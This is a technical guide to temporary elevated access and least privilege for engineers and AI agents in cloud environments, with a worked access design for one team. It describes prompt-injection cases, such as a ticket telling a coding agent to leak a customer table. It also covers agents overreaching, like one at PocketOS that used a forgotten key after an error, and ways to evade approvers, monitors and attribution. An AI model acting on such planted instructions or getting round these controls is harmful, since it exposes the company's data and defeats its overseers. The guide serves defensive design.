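Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM) has two kinds of role assignment, active and eligible. Users with an active assignment can use the role immediately, while those with an eligible assignment must first activate it, for example by passing a login check, giving a reason or getting approval. Either kind can be permanent or have an end date.

Microsoft points out that an eligible user ends up with the same access as a permanent one. Eligibility changes when Maya holds a permission, but not what it allows her to do. If the company makes all eight engineers eligible for full administrator rights, each elevation will still give an engineer far more access than most repairs need.

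### One elevation from request to removal

Suppose the example company keeps its staff directory in Entra and connects it to AWS. Maya needs to change a setting on the production database. The permission to do so belongs to a directory group, which is normally empty, and she gets it by joining the group for an hour:

1. **Eligibility.** Months earlier, an administrator made Maya eligible to join the group for a year.
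2. **Request and reason.** Maya selects the group, asks for one hour and explains why she needs it.
3. **Policy check.** PIM checks that she is eligible and that an hour is within the maximum. It can also make her log in again.
4. **Approval.** PIM emails the approvers, and one of them accepts.
5. **Grant.** PIM adds Maya to the group, and the directory passes the change to AWS, usually within 2–10 minutes.
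6. **Use.** She opens an AWS session with the group's permission set and changes the setting. AWS logs what she does.
7. **Removal.** After an hour, PIM takes her out of the group without anyone having to remember.

Several of these checks are weaker than they look. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, which covers the equivalent settings for Azure roles, says that an administrator can require a ticket number but that PIM doesn't check it against any ticketing system, so Maya could type any number. PIM may also accept a second login factor that she supplied earlier in the day, so a thief who took over her open session might face no new check. The company can require a fresh login for every activation, but that login also covers any other roles she activates in the next ten minutes.

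The checks also apply only at activation. Maya might activate the role on a company laptop and then use it from an unmanaged one, unless a separate login rule prevents that.

Removal can take much longer than the hour suggests. AWS works through a case with a one-hour group membership and one-hour sessions. After the membership ends, Maya may take up to another hour to lose access to the connected application, and a session that she opens at the last moment runs for its full length:

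longest access = membership + delay in removal + session = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 hours

AWS corrected its description of these windows in June 2025. Changing settings can't shorten them much, because group memberships last at least 30 minutes and these AWS sessions last at least an hour. To end access sooner, an administrator also has to block the open session.

### The equivalents at AWS and Google Cloud

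AWS publishes an open-source application called TEAM for customers who want to run their own system. AWS's *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* also lists products from Apono, CyberArk, Okta and Tenable that AWS has checked against a common set of requirements. Google Cloud has its own service, Privileged Access Manager. The steps are much the same, but the terms differ:

| Service | Permission to ask | Temporary access | Approval |
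|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft PIM | Eligible assignment | Activated assignment | Optional |
| AWS TEAM | Eligibility policy | Temporary permission set assignment | Set by an approval policy |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | Entitlement | Grant | Optional, with up to two levels in sequence |

AWS's *Solution workflow* describes how TEAM waits for the approved start time, links the person to the permission set, and deletes the link when the approved period ends. Approvers can request access for themselves but can't approve their own requests. Either the requester or an approver can end the access early, though sessions already open may continue, as with PIM. TEAM therefore keeps collecting activity records for an hour after the elevation ends.

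According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, a requester can narrow an elevation further by asking for only some of the roles and resources that an entitlement covers, and by ending the grant as soon as the work is done. Maya could request access to one database from an entitlement that covers ten and end the grant after eight minutes.

### Privilege-hours

A company can measure the effect of these changes in privilege-hours, the number of hours for which its principals hold a sensitive permission. If Maya has permanent administrator rights, she holds them for 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week. If she instead elevates three times for an hour each, she holds them for three:

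reduction = 1 − 3/168 ≈ 98%

If each elevation stays usable for the full three hours in AWS's example, access totals nine hours and the reduction is about 95%. The company should therefore count access time until the last session ends.

The measure suits the threat of stolen credentials very well. If a thief copies Maya's AWS credentials at a random moment and can't activate the role, the credentials have only about a 2% chance of carrying administrator rights. But an intruder who controls her laptop can wait for her next elevation, which is probably only a few days away at three a week, and may be able to use it alongside her.

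Maya's own mistakes don't fall by 98% either, because she makes most of her administrative errors while doing administrative work, when she has elevated access. Just-in-time access does protect against her typing a production command into the wrong window when she doesn't have elevated access.

Privilege-hours also count an hour of permission to read logs the same as an hour of permission to delete databases. The company can correct for this by giving each permission a weight:

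weighted privilege-hours = sum of (power of the permission × hours held)

No weighting captures speed, however. An hour would have been ample for both the PocketOS deletion and the Cloudflare export.

### What remains at "zero"

Under zero standing privilege, a principal holds sensitive permissions only for an approved, limited period. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this for agents' credentials, but also recommends giving each agent some baseline permissions of its own. "Zero" can therefore apply at most to sensitive permissions, and even some sensitive access persists.

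If Maya is eligible for administrator rights, a thief who can log in as her and pass the activation checks can get those rights at any time of the week, even though she holds them for only three hours of it. If nobody has to approve her requests, the thief only has to get past the login check.

The granting service must always be able to grant permissions, and somebody must be able to administer it. So that a company can't lock itself out, PIM does not let anyone remove the last active assignment for two of its most powerful roles, Global Administrator and Privileged Role Administrator.

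Emergency accounts with permanent administrator rights also add privilege-hours. If all eight engineers elevate for three hours a week, they add 24 privilege-hours between them. Two emergency accounts add 336, fourteen times as many. Keeping these accounts may be sensible because they let the company recover from a failure, but it should include their hours in its total.

Agents can create a less visible exception to zero standing privilege when their requests are approved automatically. Suppose the deployment agent makes 20 releases a day and gets a 15-minute grant for each. It holds the permission for five hours a day, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. But if the granting service approves every request, a hijacked agent can get the permission at any time, so in practice the agent still has standing access.

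Automatic approval is useful when it depends on something the agent can't produce by itself. For example, the service could grant production access only for a particular release that an engineer has approved. A hijacked agent then couldn't get access just by asking repeatedly. If the rule instead accepts any open ticket, and the agent can open tickets, the rule does little more than add a log entry.

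### Protecting the granting service

An intruder who controls the granting service can make anyone an administrator, so the company has to guard the service at least as closely as production. The safeguards have to cover everyone who can weaken its checks, including people whose job titles don't mention the service. In PIM, for example, login rules can set what a user must do to activate a role, and Microsoft warns that anyone who manages those rules can change or remove the requirements. PIM falls back on a second login factor if nobody has written the linked rule yet, but not if someone has switched the rule off or exempted a user.

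Gaps can also appear by accident. Azure doesn't pass PIM's role settings down from a subscription to the resource groups inside it, so a company that requires approval for a role on the whole subscription has to set the same requirement on each resource group where people can activate that role. Google Cloud's service adds temporary entries to ordinary access policies, so another tool that rewrites those policies can disrupt it. Google Cloud warns customers about this if they manage their policies with Terraform, a program that sets up cloud resources from written definitions.

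The example company can take several precautions:

- Keep the service in its own account, with two or three administrators who elevate for that work too and need a colleague's approval.
- Send an alert to people outside that group whenever somebody changes an eligibility list, an approver or an activation rule.
- Put an organisation-wide limit on the production account that the service can't edit, so that even a fraudulent grant can't switch off logging.
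- Never make an agent an administrator of the service.

The alerts matter most, because an administrator who can rewrite the rules can remove the approval requirement before making a request. Microsoft Entra blocks agents from many of the most powerful roles and doesn't let administrators consent to exceptions.

### Emergency access

The service that grants access may be down when the company most needs it. Engineers then need another way into production, often called break-glass access after the glass over a fire alarm. AWS's *Break glass access* lists the situations that justify it: the identity provider fails or has a security incident, AWS's sign-on service fails, or the company loses its entire cloud or identity team.

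These failures need different emergency access routes. If only AWS's sign-on service fails, engineers can sign in to AWS directly through the company's identity provider, with their usual credentials. AWS notes that this works only while the identity provider and the core of AWS's access system are available. If the identity provider fails, the company needs a login that doesn't depend on it. AWS applies the same reasoning to EKS, its service for running containers, where the emergency route keeps working because it doesn't depend on an outside directory.

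Google Cloud's service can give emergency responders access without approval, so they don't have to wait for an approver. They still depend on the service to grant that access, so the company needs a separate way to let them in during an outage.

The company has to set all this up in advance, because creating the emergency route requires the access that an outage takes away. Microsoft recommends two or more emergency accounts, for use only when normal administrator accounts don't work. The example company could protect each account with a hardware key, store the keys in separate locked places, and require two people to open each place. Every use should set off an alarm and be recorded in the log account. After each use, the company should replace the credentials and review what people did with them.

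Twice a year, two engineers should log in by this route and carry out a harmless task. Otherwise the company may discover during an outage that a key has stopped working or that the only person who knew the procedure has left.

No agent should be able to use the emergency accounts or read their credentials. An agent that hits an error may look for another way to finish its task, as the one at PocketOS did, and an emergency credential would give it the widest access in the company.

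### How an agent requests elevation

Much of the elevation process is designed for people. A program can't tap a security key, and any justification it enters is only text it generated. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* explains that administrators can't make applications or other software identities eligible for Azure roles, because software can't perform the activation steps.

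Microsoft offers agents a different option, the access package, which bundles permissions and group memberships for a limited time. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, an agent or its human sponsor can request a package, or an administrator can assign one directly. The sponsor gets a warning before the access expires and can request an extension, which needs new approval. If the sponsor leaves the company, Entra makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. Access packages suit work that lasts for weeks better than a two-minute repair.

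Google Cloud lets agents use the same just-in-time access service as people, so an agent can hold no permanent role and elevate its own access when a task requires it. Google Cloud also lets agents approve requests, for example after checking a ticket. The company should be wary of using agents as approvers, because if the approving agent reads the ticket's text, a customer or a hijacked agent could write a ticket that persuades it. An ordinary program that checks the ticket's status, owner and resource would do the same job and could not be persuaded.

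### Rules, people and plans

When the incident-response agent asks to restart the orders replica at 02:14, an automatic rule can decide in milliseconds. It might allow one restart if the monitoring system has an open alarm for that replica and nobody has restarted it in the past hour. Such a rule is consistent and unaffected by fatigue, but it only covers cases that somebody foresaw and can't assess whether a restart is wise.

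A human approver can consider the circumstances of a request, but only if they are awake and know the system. PIM lets a company choose approvers who hold no roles at all, so a manager who doesn't know the database could end up approving changes to it. If the on-call engineer who must approve a fix takes ten minutes to wake up and log in, customers have a broken product for ten more minutes. In Google Cloud's service, a request expires if nobody decides within 24 hours.

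Approving a plan in advance combines some advantages of both. The agent submits a list of steps, an engineer approves the list once, and the granting service issues each permission when the agent reaches that step. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of prompts. For the replica, the plan might be:

1. Read the replica's logs and measurements.
2. Restart orders-replica, once.
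3. Check for ten minutes that it keeps up with the main database.

The plan an engineer approves has to list specific actions and resources. If it only says "fix the database", the granting service has nothing to check the agent's requests against. The agent should need new approval for anything not on the list, including a second restart if the plan lists only one.

The agent can't plan a repair until it has read the logs, so the company can use an automatic rule to grant read-only access for the investigation and require an approved plan for the repair. For recurring faults, engineers can write and approve the repair plan months earlier, during working hours. They should be more suspicious of a plan that the agent writes after reading the logs, because the logs may contain an attacker's text. The engineer reviewing such a plan should look at the listed actions and give little weight to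 the agent's explanation.

### How well people approve

People approve most of what agents ask for. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. At the time, the program asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic cited the figure to explain why it was introducing an automatic check. In August, it put the share at 97%.

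How often reviewers catch dangerous requests is better evidence of their care than how often they approve, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

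The testers knew that they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. They might have been more careful with their own company's database. Anthropic also sells the automatic check. Still, the decline over a session fits what NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST compares it to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent's repeated approval requests can have the same effect without an attacker. NIST adds that a reflexive approval no longer shows that a person took responsibility for the action, which was much of the reason for asking.

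Fatigue also leads people to create standing privileges. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules let any program written in a language such as Python run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

All these figures come from people supervising their own coding agents. An administrator reviewing a colleague's request for elevated access sees fewer requests, knows the person and can call to ask about it. The testers did better early in a session, which suggests that fewer requests would help, but even then they missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands. The company can test its own approvers by occasionally sending requests they should refuse, such as one that cites a closed ticket, and counting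 how many they approve.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may often have rejected a plan because they wanted a different design, so the 39% figure shows that they read plans and had opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

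An automatic check by a model can miss dangerous actions. In Anthropic's March tests, its check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. Its system also stops the agent and refers the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, a rule that the example company could copy for its granting service.

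The company makes the best use of its engineers' attention by asking for it rarely. It can use rules to settle routine requests and plans to combine several decisions into one. Engineers then see only a handful of requests a week, each for something they can't easily undo.

### Elastic least privilege

Approvals and time limits usually treat each request separately. Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, also takes account of what an agent already holds and how often it has asked. It has five parts:

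- The **baseline** is the small set of permissions that the agent always has.
- The **envelope** is the most it can get without its owner changing the policy.
- The **ceiling** forbids some actions outright, along with dangerous combinations such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. No budget or approval can override it.
- A **lease** is a temporary grant of one extra permission. More powerful permissions have shorter maximum leases.
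- The **budget** pays for leases. It refills steadily, and when it reaches zero the agent loses every extra permission at once.

Budgets for risky access are older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff a yearly supply of risk tokens to spend on access to documents. Later designers worried that such decisions would burden people. Software can make them before every step without getting tired, so Parkinson and colleagues show the agent how much of its budget each permission would use and how much is going to permissions it isn't using. The agent can return a permission early to save budget.

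The cost of holding extra permissions is:

cost per minute = risk multiplier × sum of (power × repeat surcharge)

Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The risk multiplier is 1.5 if the session has one of the three properties in the forbidden combination and 3 if it has two. The ceiling prevents a session from having all three. The repeat surcharge rises with each request and fades over time, so it quickly becomes large during a burst of requests.

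In the paper's main example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so its session already has one property. Writing to a public repository adds a second. The agent reads the code for six minutes to find the fault, then gets write access, fixes the fault and returns both permissions six minutes later:

| Minutes | Extra permissions | Cost per minute | Total |
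|---|---|---|---|
| 40–46 | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46–52 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 3 × 1.22) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| | | | **93** |

The 1.22 is added for asking again after six minutes. If the agent had taken both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have accumulated 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 in all.

This is an illustrative simulation with no real agent, and Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to make the behaviour easy to see. The comparison also combines the effects of two good habits. An agent that took both permissions at the start but returned them after the same 12 minutes would have used 12 × 12 = 144 units. Returning the permissions promptly therefore accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and waiting to ask for write access accounts for the other 51. A company could get the larger saving without a budget by ending each grant when its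 task closes.

A second simulation tests the budget against an attack like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub. The hijacked agent requests access to one private repository a minute, and its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gets access to eight repositories before too little budget remains for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request covering 22 repositories, when the agent's task was to summarize issues, and doesn't approve it. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight.

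By then it has held each of them for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read them. The ceiling prevents the leak by blocking the agent's attempts to publish, even after the private access has ended. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure but not harm, and they recommend separate approval for each use of a permission whose misuse is irreversible.

With their numbers, an agent could also regain standing access by renewing small leases. The budget refills at 5 units a minute, and read access to one repository uses about 1.5. Renewing that lease every hour adds a surcharge of roughly 8%, which brings the total to about 1.6 units a minute, so the agent could keep the access indefinitely. Write access to a public repository uses at least 9 units a minute and would eventually exhaust the budget. The owner therefore has to check that any permission the agent shouldn't be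 able to keep uses the budget faster than it refills.

The guarantees depend on every route to a resource passing through the service that issues permissions. If an agent uses a forgotten key on a disk, like the one at PocketOS, that use doesn't count against its budget. Somebody also has to label correctly which data is sensitive and which tools can send data out. An attacker could deliberately drain the budget to stop legitimate work, and high prices could show a hijacked agent where the valuable data is.

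Nobody yet knows whether agents would respond to the prices. The tests of privilege labels are only partly encouraging, since labels alone had less effect than an explicit instruction. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no prices, those given only an instruction, those that see prices without a limit, and those with an enforced budget. They also propose testing whether owners make better decisions when they receive one combined request with an explanation built from the issuing service's records.

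Elastic least privilege also includes a slower adjustment to an agent's baseline permissions. The system suggests adding a permission if the agent has leased it in most of its recent tasks, and removing one that goes unused. The owner decides in both cases. Frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, but the company may still prefer to grant a dangerous one for a few minutes at a time.

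## A worked access design for one team

The example company can now combine these parts into an access design for its eight engineers, two analysts and four agents. The engineers have limited time for this work, so they first decide which agents need the strictest controls.

### Which agents need the strictest controls

The Coalition for Secure AI classifies agents by capability and risk. Capability is how freely an agent plans and acts, and risk depends on the data and systems it can reach. The coalition also has a ladder of autonomy from L0 (a fixed script) to L5 (broad authority over open-ended work), and it counts L3 and above as high capability. The company's agents might fit like this:

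| Agent | Autonomy | Class | Controls for that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reporting | L2 | Low capability, high risk | Attestation, credentials for each task, strict limits on data |
| Coding | L3 | High capability, low risk | Short-lived narrow tokens, alerts on unusual access |
| Deployment | L2 | High capability, high risk | Short-lived identities, delegation, continuous checks, human involvement |
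| Incident-response | L4 | High capability, high risk | The same as for deployment |

The incident-response agent is the easiest of the four to place, because the coalition uses an incident remediation agent as its example of L4.

The deployment agent follows the same few steps every time, which makes it low-capability on the ladder. But the coalition also gives "admin/devops" as an example of the top class. The company should put the agent in that class, because a bad release can affect every customer even if the agent did little planning.

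The coding agent is low-risk only while its code stays in the test account. The company can keep classifying the agent as low-risk and treat adding its code to the product as a high-risk step, with an engineer reviewing every change. The cost-reporting agent reads confidential bills, which the classification groups with customer records even though the bills are much less sensitive.

The top class also requires human involvement but doesn't specify how much. If an engineer approved every call the deployment agent made, she would see the same four calls up to twenty times a day. Elsewhere the coalition reserves human approval for high-impact or irreversible actions, so the company asks for approval once per release and for unusual repairs.

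### The access table

Ruth owns the coding agent, Maya the incident-response agent, and Tom the deployment and cost-reporting agents. Each agent has a deputy owner. Maya and Ruth also administer the access system. "Redacted logs" are logs from which software has removed customers' names and addresses.

| Principal | Identity | Owner | Everyday permissions | Ceiling | Token lifetime | Needs elevation | Approver |
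|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Own login with a security key | The engineer | Build in test; read production measurements and redacted logs | No switching off logs, no permanent keys | 8 hours; 1 hour when elevated | Any production change | Another engineer |
| Engineer on call | Same login, plus the on-call group | The engineer | As above | As above | As above | Repairs and deletions | Nobody for repairs; another engineer for deletions |
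| Access administrator | Same login | The engineer | As above | As above | As above | Changes to roles, ceilings or approvers | The other administrator |
| Analyst | Own login with a security key | The analyst | Read usage data without names, and own teams' bills | Read-only, no production systems | 8 hours; 1 hour when elevated | Records of individual customers | An access administrator |
| Coding agent | coding/run number | Ruth | Change one repository per ticket; use the test account | No production, no merging, no access rules | 1 hour, renewed for up to 8 | A second repository | The engineer who assigned the ticket |
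| Deployment agent | deployment/run number | Tom | Read finished builds | Release signed code and move traffic; no deletion | 15 minutes | Each release or rollback | An engineer who didn't write the change; a rule for rollbacks |
| Cost-reporting agent | cost-reporting | Tom | Read all bills and usage files; write one report | Nothing further | 15 minutes, once a week | Nothing | Nobody |
| Incident-response agent | incident-response/copy number | Maya | Read measurements and redacted logs | Restart, roll back, change settings; no deletion | 1 hour to read, 15 minutes to repair | Every repair | A rule for one restart per alarm; the engineer on call for the rest |

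When someone asks an agent to act for them, the intersection rule narrows these permissions further. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) recommends two more limits, which the registry can hold: a declared mode of working (autonomous, delegated or supervised) and a cap on the number of copies running at once. A cap of 20 would let the incident-response agent handle a night with many incidents while preventing a fault from starting thousands of copies.

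### Choices that could go the other way

The engineer on call can begin a repair without approval, because on this team getting approval would mean waking a colleague while customers waited. The other engineers get an alert instead, and deletions still require two people. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after its December outage, but a company that size can find a second engineer at any hour. A smaller company might sensibly require approval for repairs too if its customers can tolerate an hour's outage.

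The incident-response agent can't delete anything, even with approval, because the tests of Claude Code users suggest that tired approvers miss most dangerous requests. An engineer has to carry out deletions by hand, which is slower, but deletions are rare.

The cost-reporting agent keeps a standing permission, although the coalition advises otherwise for agents of its class. Requiring it to request access each week, with a rule that always approved the request, would add a log entry and one more thing that could break. The company should reconsider if its usage files start to include customers' names.

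The coding agent's freedom in the test account is safe only while the data there is fake. If an engineer copies the customer database into the test account to investigate a bug, the agent can read it on every coding run. The company therefore bans such copies, and software scans the test account for them each night.

The company also has to choose where agent identities come from. AWS is previewing a service that gives each agent or program its own SPIFFE identity (林, 2026, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*), which could spare the company from running SPIRE itself. The service is free during the preview and works with AWS's container service, EKS, and parts of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Its certificates last 12 hours by default. The company should have an administrator cut that to one hour, because a thief with a certificate and its private key might otherwise be able to request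 new 15-minute tokens for half a day.

Giving each agent its own AWS role and container is enough for now. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, a news report from 2 December, found no prices or release dates for the new identities. It also points out that an agent running under a broad role keeps that role's permissions "whatever label its identity carries".

### Tools that offer only one broad key

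Suppose the company sends outage notices through an email service that issues a single API key. Anyone holding the key can read every contact, send any message and delete the whole contact list. The incident-response agent only needs to send one standard notice.

Before connecting the agent, the company should check whether the service offers a better login, as some tools for agents do. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for November 2026 describe agents connecting to outside MCP servers through ordinary AWS roles, without a separate key for each server. This works only with servers that AWS's access system protects.

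If the key is the only option, the company puts it in a credential proxy and lists the requests that each agent may make. The incident-response agent may only send the outage template to subscribers, at most twice an hour. Some services receive every kind of request at the same web address, so the proxy must read the body of each request to distinguish sending from deleting. An engineer can test the rule by sending the proxy a request from the agent's sandbox to delete a dummy contact.

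The email service's log will show the same key for everyone, so the company relies on the proxy's log to identify the agent. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes an agent identity that stays the same whether the agent uses AWS roles, OAuth tokens or API keys for outside services. If the AWS log and the proxy's log both record that identity, an investigator can trace the agent from AWS to the email service.

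The key remains a standing privilege for anyone who controls the proxy, so the company should replace it on a schedule and whenever an access administrator leaves. If the proxy can't separate harmless requests from destructive ones, the company can open a second account with the service that contains only what the agent needs. If that isn't possible either, the agent should draft the notice and a person should send it.

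### Agents on an employee's laptop

An agent that runs under an engineer's own account on her laptop can reach production whenever she has elevated access. The company allows local agents but supplies a container for them that can access only the project folder and assume only the coding agent's role. Engineers do their elevated work outside the container and must touch their security key for each elevation.

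Some engineers will still run agents outside the container, and the company needs to recognise them in the logs. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrates a method for Macs:

1. A small helper program on the laptop handles every request for AWS credentials.
2. The helper looks for the labels that coding agents leave in their environment variables, such as Claude Code's session number.
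3. An Apple feature in macOS 27 lets the company's identity provider verify that the request came from an unaltered copy of the helper.
4. The provider adds the agent's name, its session and the laptop's serial number to the signed token, and AWS copies them into its log beside the person's name.

The last step uses a feature AWS recently added, which lets one log entry hold both names. A policy can also use the label, for example to let Maya open a file but refuse the same request when an agent makes it for her.

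Steele calls the detection "best-effort", because a malicious agent could start a command with a clean environment and appear to be the engineer. An AI wrote the demonstration code, which Steele hasn't reviewed closely. The company can use the labels to improve its logs, but it needs the container to keep agents away from an engineer's own credentials.

An agent could also get credentials by asking the user for them. NIST warns that this could happen through elicitation, an MCP feature that collects extra information from the user during a task. Engineers should refuse any request for credentials, since the helper already supplies the ones an agent is allowed to have.

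### Four events under the design and under shared keys

The baseline for comparison is a company in which all fourteen people and agents have copies of the same permanent administrator keys, one for each account. These results are reasoned from the access table. Nobody has measured them. Under the full design:

| Event | Still reachable | For how long | What the log shows | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
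| The coding agent reads a malicious instruction | One repository and the test account | At most 8 hours, but bad code stays until somebody finds it | The run, the ticket and the refused requests | Ruth, her deputy or the engineer who assigned the ticket |
| A thief steals a deployment token | Builds and settings of one service, and its older versions | At most 15 minutes | The deployment agent's name with an unfamiliar network address | Tom, his deputy or an access administrator |
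| The incident-response agent proposes deleting the wrong database | Only what an engineer can delete | While the engineer is elevated, up to about 3 hours | The proposal, the refusal and what the engineer did next | The engineer on call or the second approver |
| Tom leaves | Whatever his open sessions allow | Up to 8 hours, or minutes if an administrator blocks them | His last actions and each agent's new owner | An access administrator |

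With shared keys, the answers hardly vary. Anyone with the keys can reach everything in all three accounts, including the logs, until somebody replaces the keys everywhere. The logs identify users only as "admin", and disabling a key locks out everyone else who uses it.

**The malicious instruction.** A customer's ticket contains hidden instructions for the coding agent to read the customer table and post it in a reply. The agent tries but fails, because no policy in the production account gives its role access. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a calendar assistant reads an invitation containing instructions to send salary data to an outside address. The enforcement point blocks this because the user's task included neither salary data nor sending email, so it doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack.

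The attacker might still get source code if the agent can write somewhere strangers can read. The company therefore hides the agent's ticket comments from customers and restricts its outgoing connections. The agent could also put harmful code in its proposed change, which is a greater danger. If the reviewer misses the harmful code, the build system signs it, the deployment agent releases it with every check passing, and the code can then read whatever the product can. The design therefore depends heavily on that one review. With shared keys, the agent could instead read the customer table directly and post it within seconds.

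Suppose AWS issues a token for the orders service at 14:00, and a thief copies it from a log at 14:03. Until the token expires at 14:15, the thief can download builds and read the functions' settings. Lambda rejects code that the build system hasn't signed, but old versions have valid signatures, so the thief could point live traffic at last year's version and bring back a flaw that the engineers had fixed.

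A revocation may take several of those 12 minutes to spread, so restricting the role to the company's own network addresses would help more than revoking access. A thief with a shared key would have much longer, and could use it to create a second administrator login that would still work after the stolen key was replaced.

At 02:20 the storage behind orders-replica is damaged. The incident-response agent decides to delete and rebuild the replica, but mistakenly names orders-main, the live database, in its plan. The granting service rejects the plan because the agent's permission ceiling excludes deletion, and passes it to Maya, who is on call.

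Maya could make the same mistake by copying the name from the agent's message. Her request to delete should show facts taken directly from AWS, such as "orders-main: live, 212 connections, last backup 01:00", and leave out the agent's explanation. AWS also offers deletion protection, which blocks deletion until somebody switches it off. But the AWS permission for changing other database settings also allows switching off this protection, so the company's gateway has to refuse any request from the agent that would change the protection setting.

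Finding a second approver might add 15 minutes to the repair. With a shared key, the agent would delete the live database in one call, before anyone could intervene, and it would have access to the backups too.

When Tom leaves, the directory disables his login and an administrator blocks his open AWS sessions. The registry lists both of his agents as needing an owner, and Maya, the deputy for both, takes over that day. Releases and cost reports continue because neither agent runs under Tom's account. Any release he approved that the agent hasn't yet made needs a new approval.

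Tom also loses the ability to give the agents work, because the gateway checks who is asking. Teleport, which sells access software, says that when everyone uses an agent through one role, the log doesn't identify the person behind a request, and the agent's tools keep running for anyone who can still reach it. With shared keys, Tom could sign in from home until somebody replaced every copy, which the company might put off for weeks for fear of breaking the agents.

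### The order of adoption

A small company can't do all of this at once. The coalition puts the registry, separate identities and logs first, then short-lived tokens for the riskier agents, and leaves delegation chains and continuous checks until last. Surapani and colleagues would introduce enforcement outside the model earlier. For a single organisation with one agent and fixed tools, they consider it and identity essential, followed by logging.

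The two orders differ less than they appear to, because AWS already checks every request against the agent's role. Narrow roles therefore provide basic enforcement early, and the company can add its own gateway later. The costs below are estimates for a company of this size.

| Step | Reason for its place | Test | Money | Delay to work | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every agent, key and owner | Nobody can limit an agent they don't know about | Pick five keys from recent logs and name each owner | None | None | An hour a month |
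| 2. Move backups and logs beyond the reach of everyday roles | Limits the worst loss while other work continues | Restore a database; try to delete a log and fail | Storage | None | A practice restore each quarter |
| 3. Give everyone a separate identity and remove shared keys | Every later step depends on it | Trace ten production actions to one person or agent each | Security keys | Seconds per login | Updates when people or agents come and go |
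| 4. Replace permanent keys with short-lived tokens | Old leaked copies stop working | Use a copied token after it expires | Little or none | Some long jobs fail at first | Fixing renewals |
| 5. Separate test from production and narrow each role | Needs the records from step 3 | Run lists of requests that must succeed and must fail | Little | Wrong refusals, mostly in the first month | A review after each change of model or tool |
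| 6. Add temporary elevation | Tolerable once everyday roles cover routine work | Cite a closed ticket; check that access ends on time | Licences or hosting | Minutes per production change | Two emergency drills a year |
| 7. Check arguments at a gateway | The most work, and only two agents need it | Plant an instruction in a test log and watch for the refusal | Hosting | Milliseconds, plus any approvals | New rules for every new tool |

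For the first step, KBY Technologies suggests listing every program that calls a model through Bedrock, AWS's model service, along with the role each program uses, and then looking for roles that several programs share. This list will miss agents that call models elsewhere, so the company making it also has to ask its staff and check its bills.

The test for step 3 is harder to pass than it sounds. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment.

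One engineer could probably finish steps 1 to 3 in two or three weeks. These steps would remove the worst features of the baseline, though the agents would still have more access than they need. Steps 4 to 6 might take another two months alongside normal work. Step 7 is ongoing, because somebody has to maintain the gateway's rules for as long as the agents use it.

For high-capability agents, the coalition requires the gateway to refuse everything if it fails and to have a safe fallback. At the example company, the incident-response agent would stop, and the engineer on call would make repairs by hand.

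### Extending existing systems or adding a new layer

Specialists disagree about how much of this should be new. NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI want companies to extend the directories, cloud roles and OAuth servers they already have. The coalition advises them to "avoid parallel 'agent-only' IAM stacks" (IAM is identity and access management). AWS has been moving this way. In November 2026 it extended its organisation-wide resource limits to AgentCore, and those limits can now depend on the user or program named in an incoming token.

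The best argument for extending existing systems is that a company can switch off access in one place. When Tom leaves, one change in the directory takes effect everywhere. If a second system kept its own list of people and agents, the two lists would eventually differ, and an attacker could exploit whichever was out of date. Existing systems also have a longer record. Surapani and colleagues rate the evidence for workload identity and OAuth as operational, while much of the research on controlling agents' actions has reached only the prototype stage.

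Others want a separate layer to authorise each consequential action. *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, 2026) argues for this because an agent with a valid identity can use an approved tool on a resource it is allowed to reach and still do something dangerous. Whether an action is safe may depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, an ordinary role could let the incident-response agent read customer records during an approved investigation and then post an update on the public status page, even though the update could expose those records.

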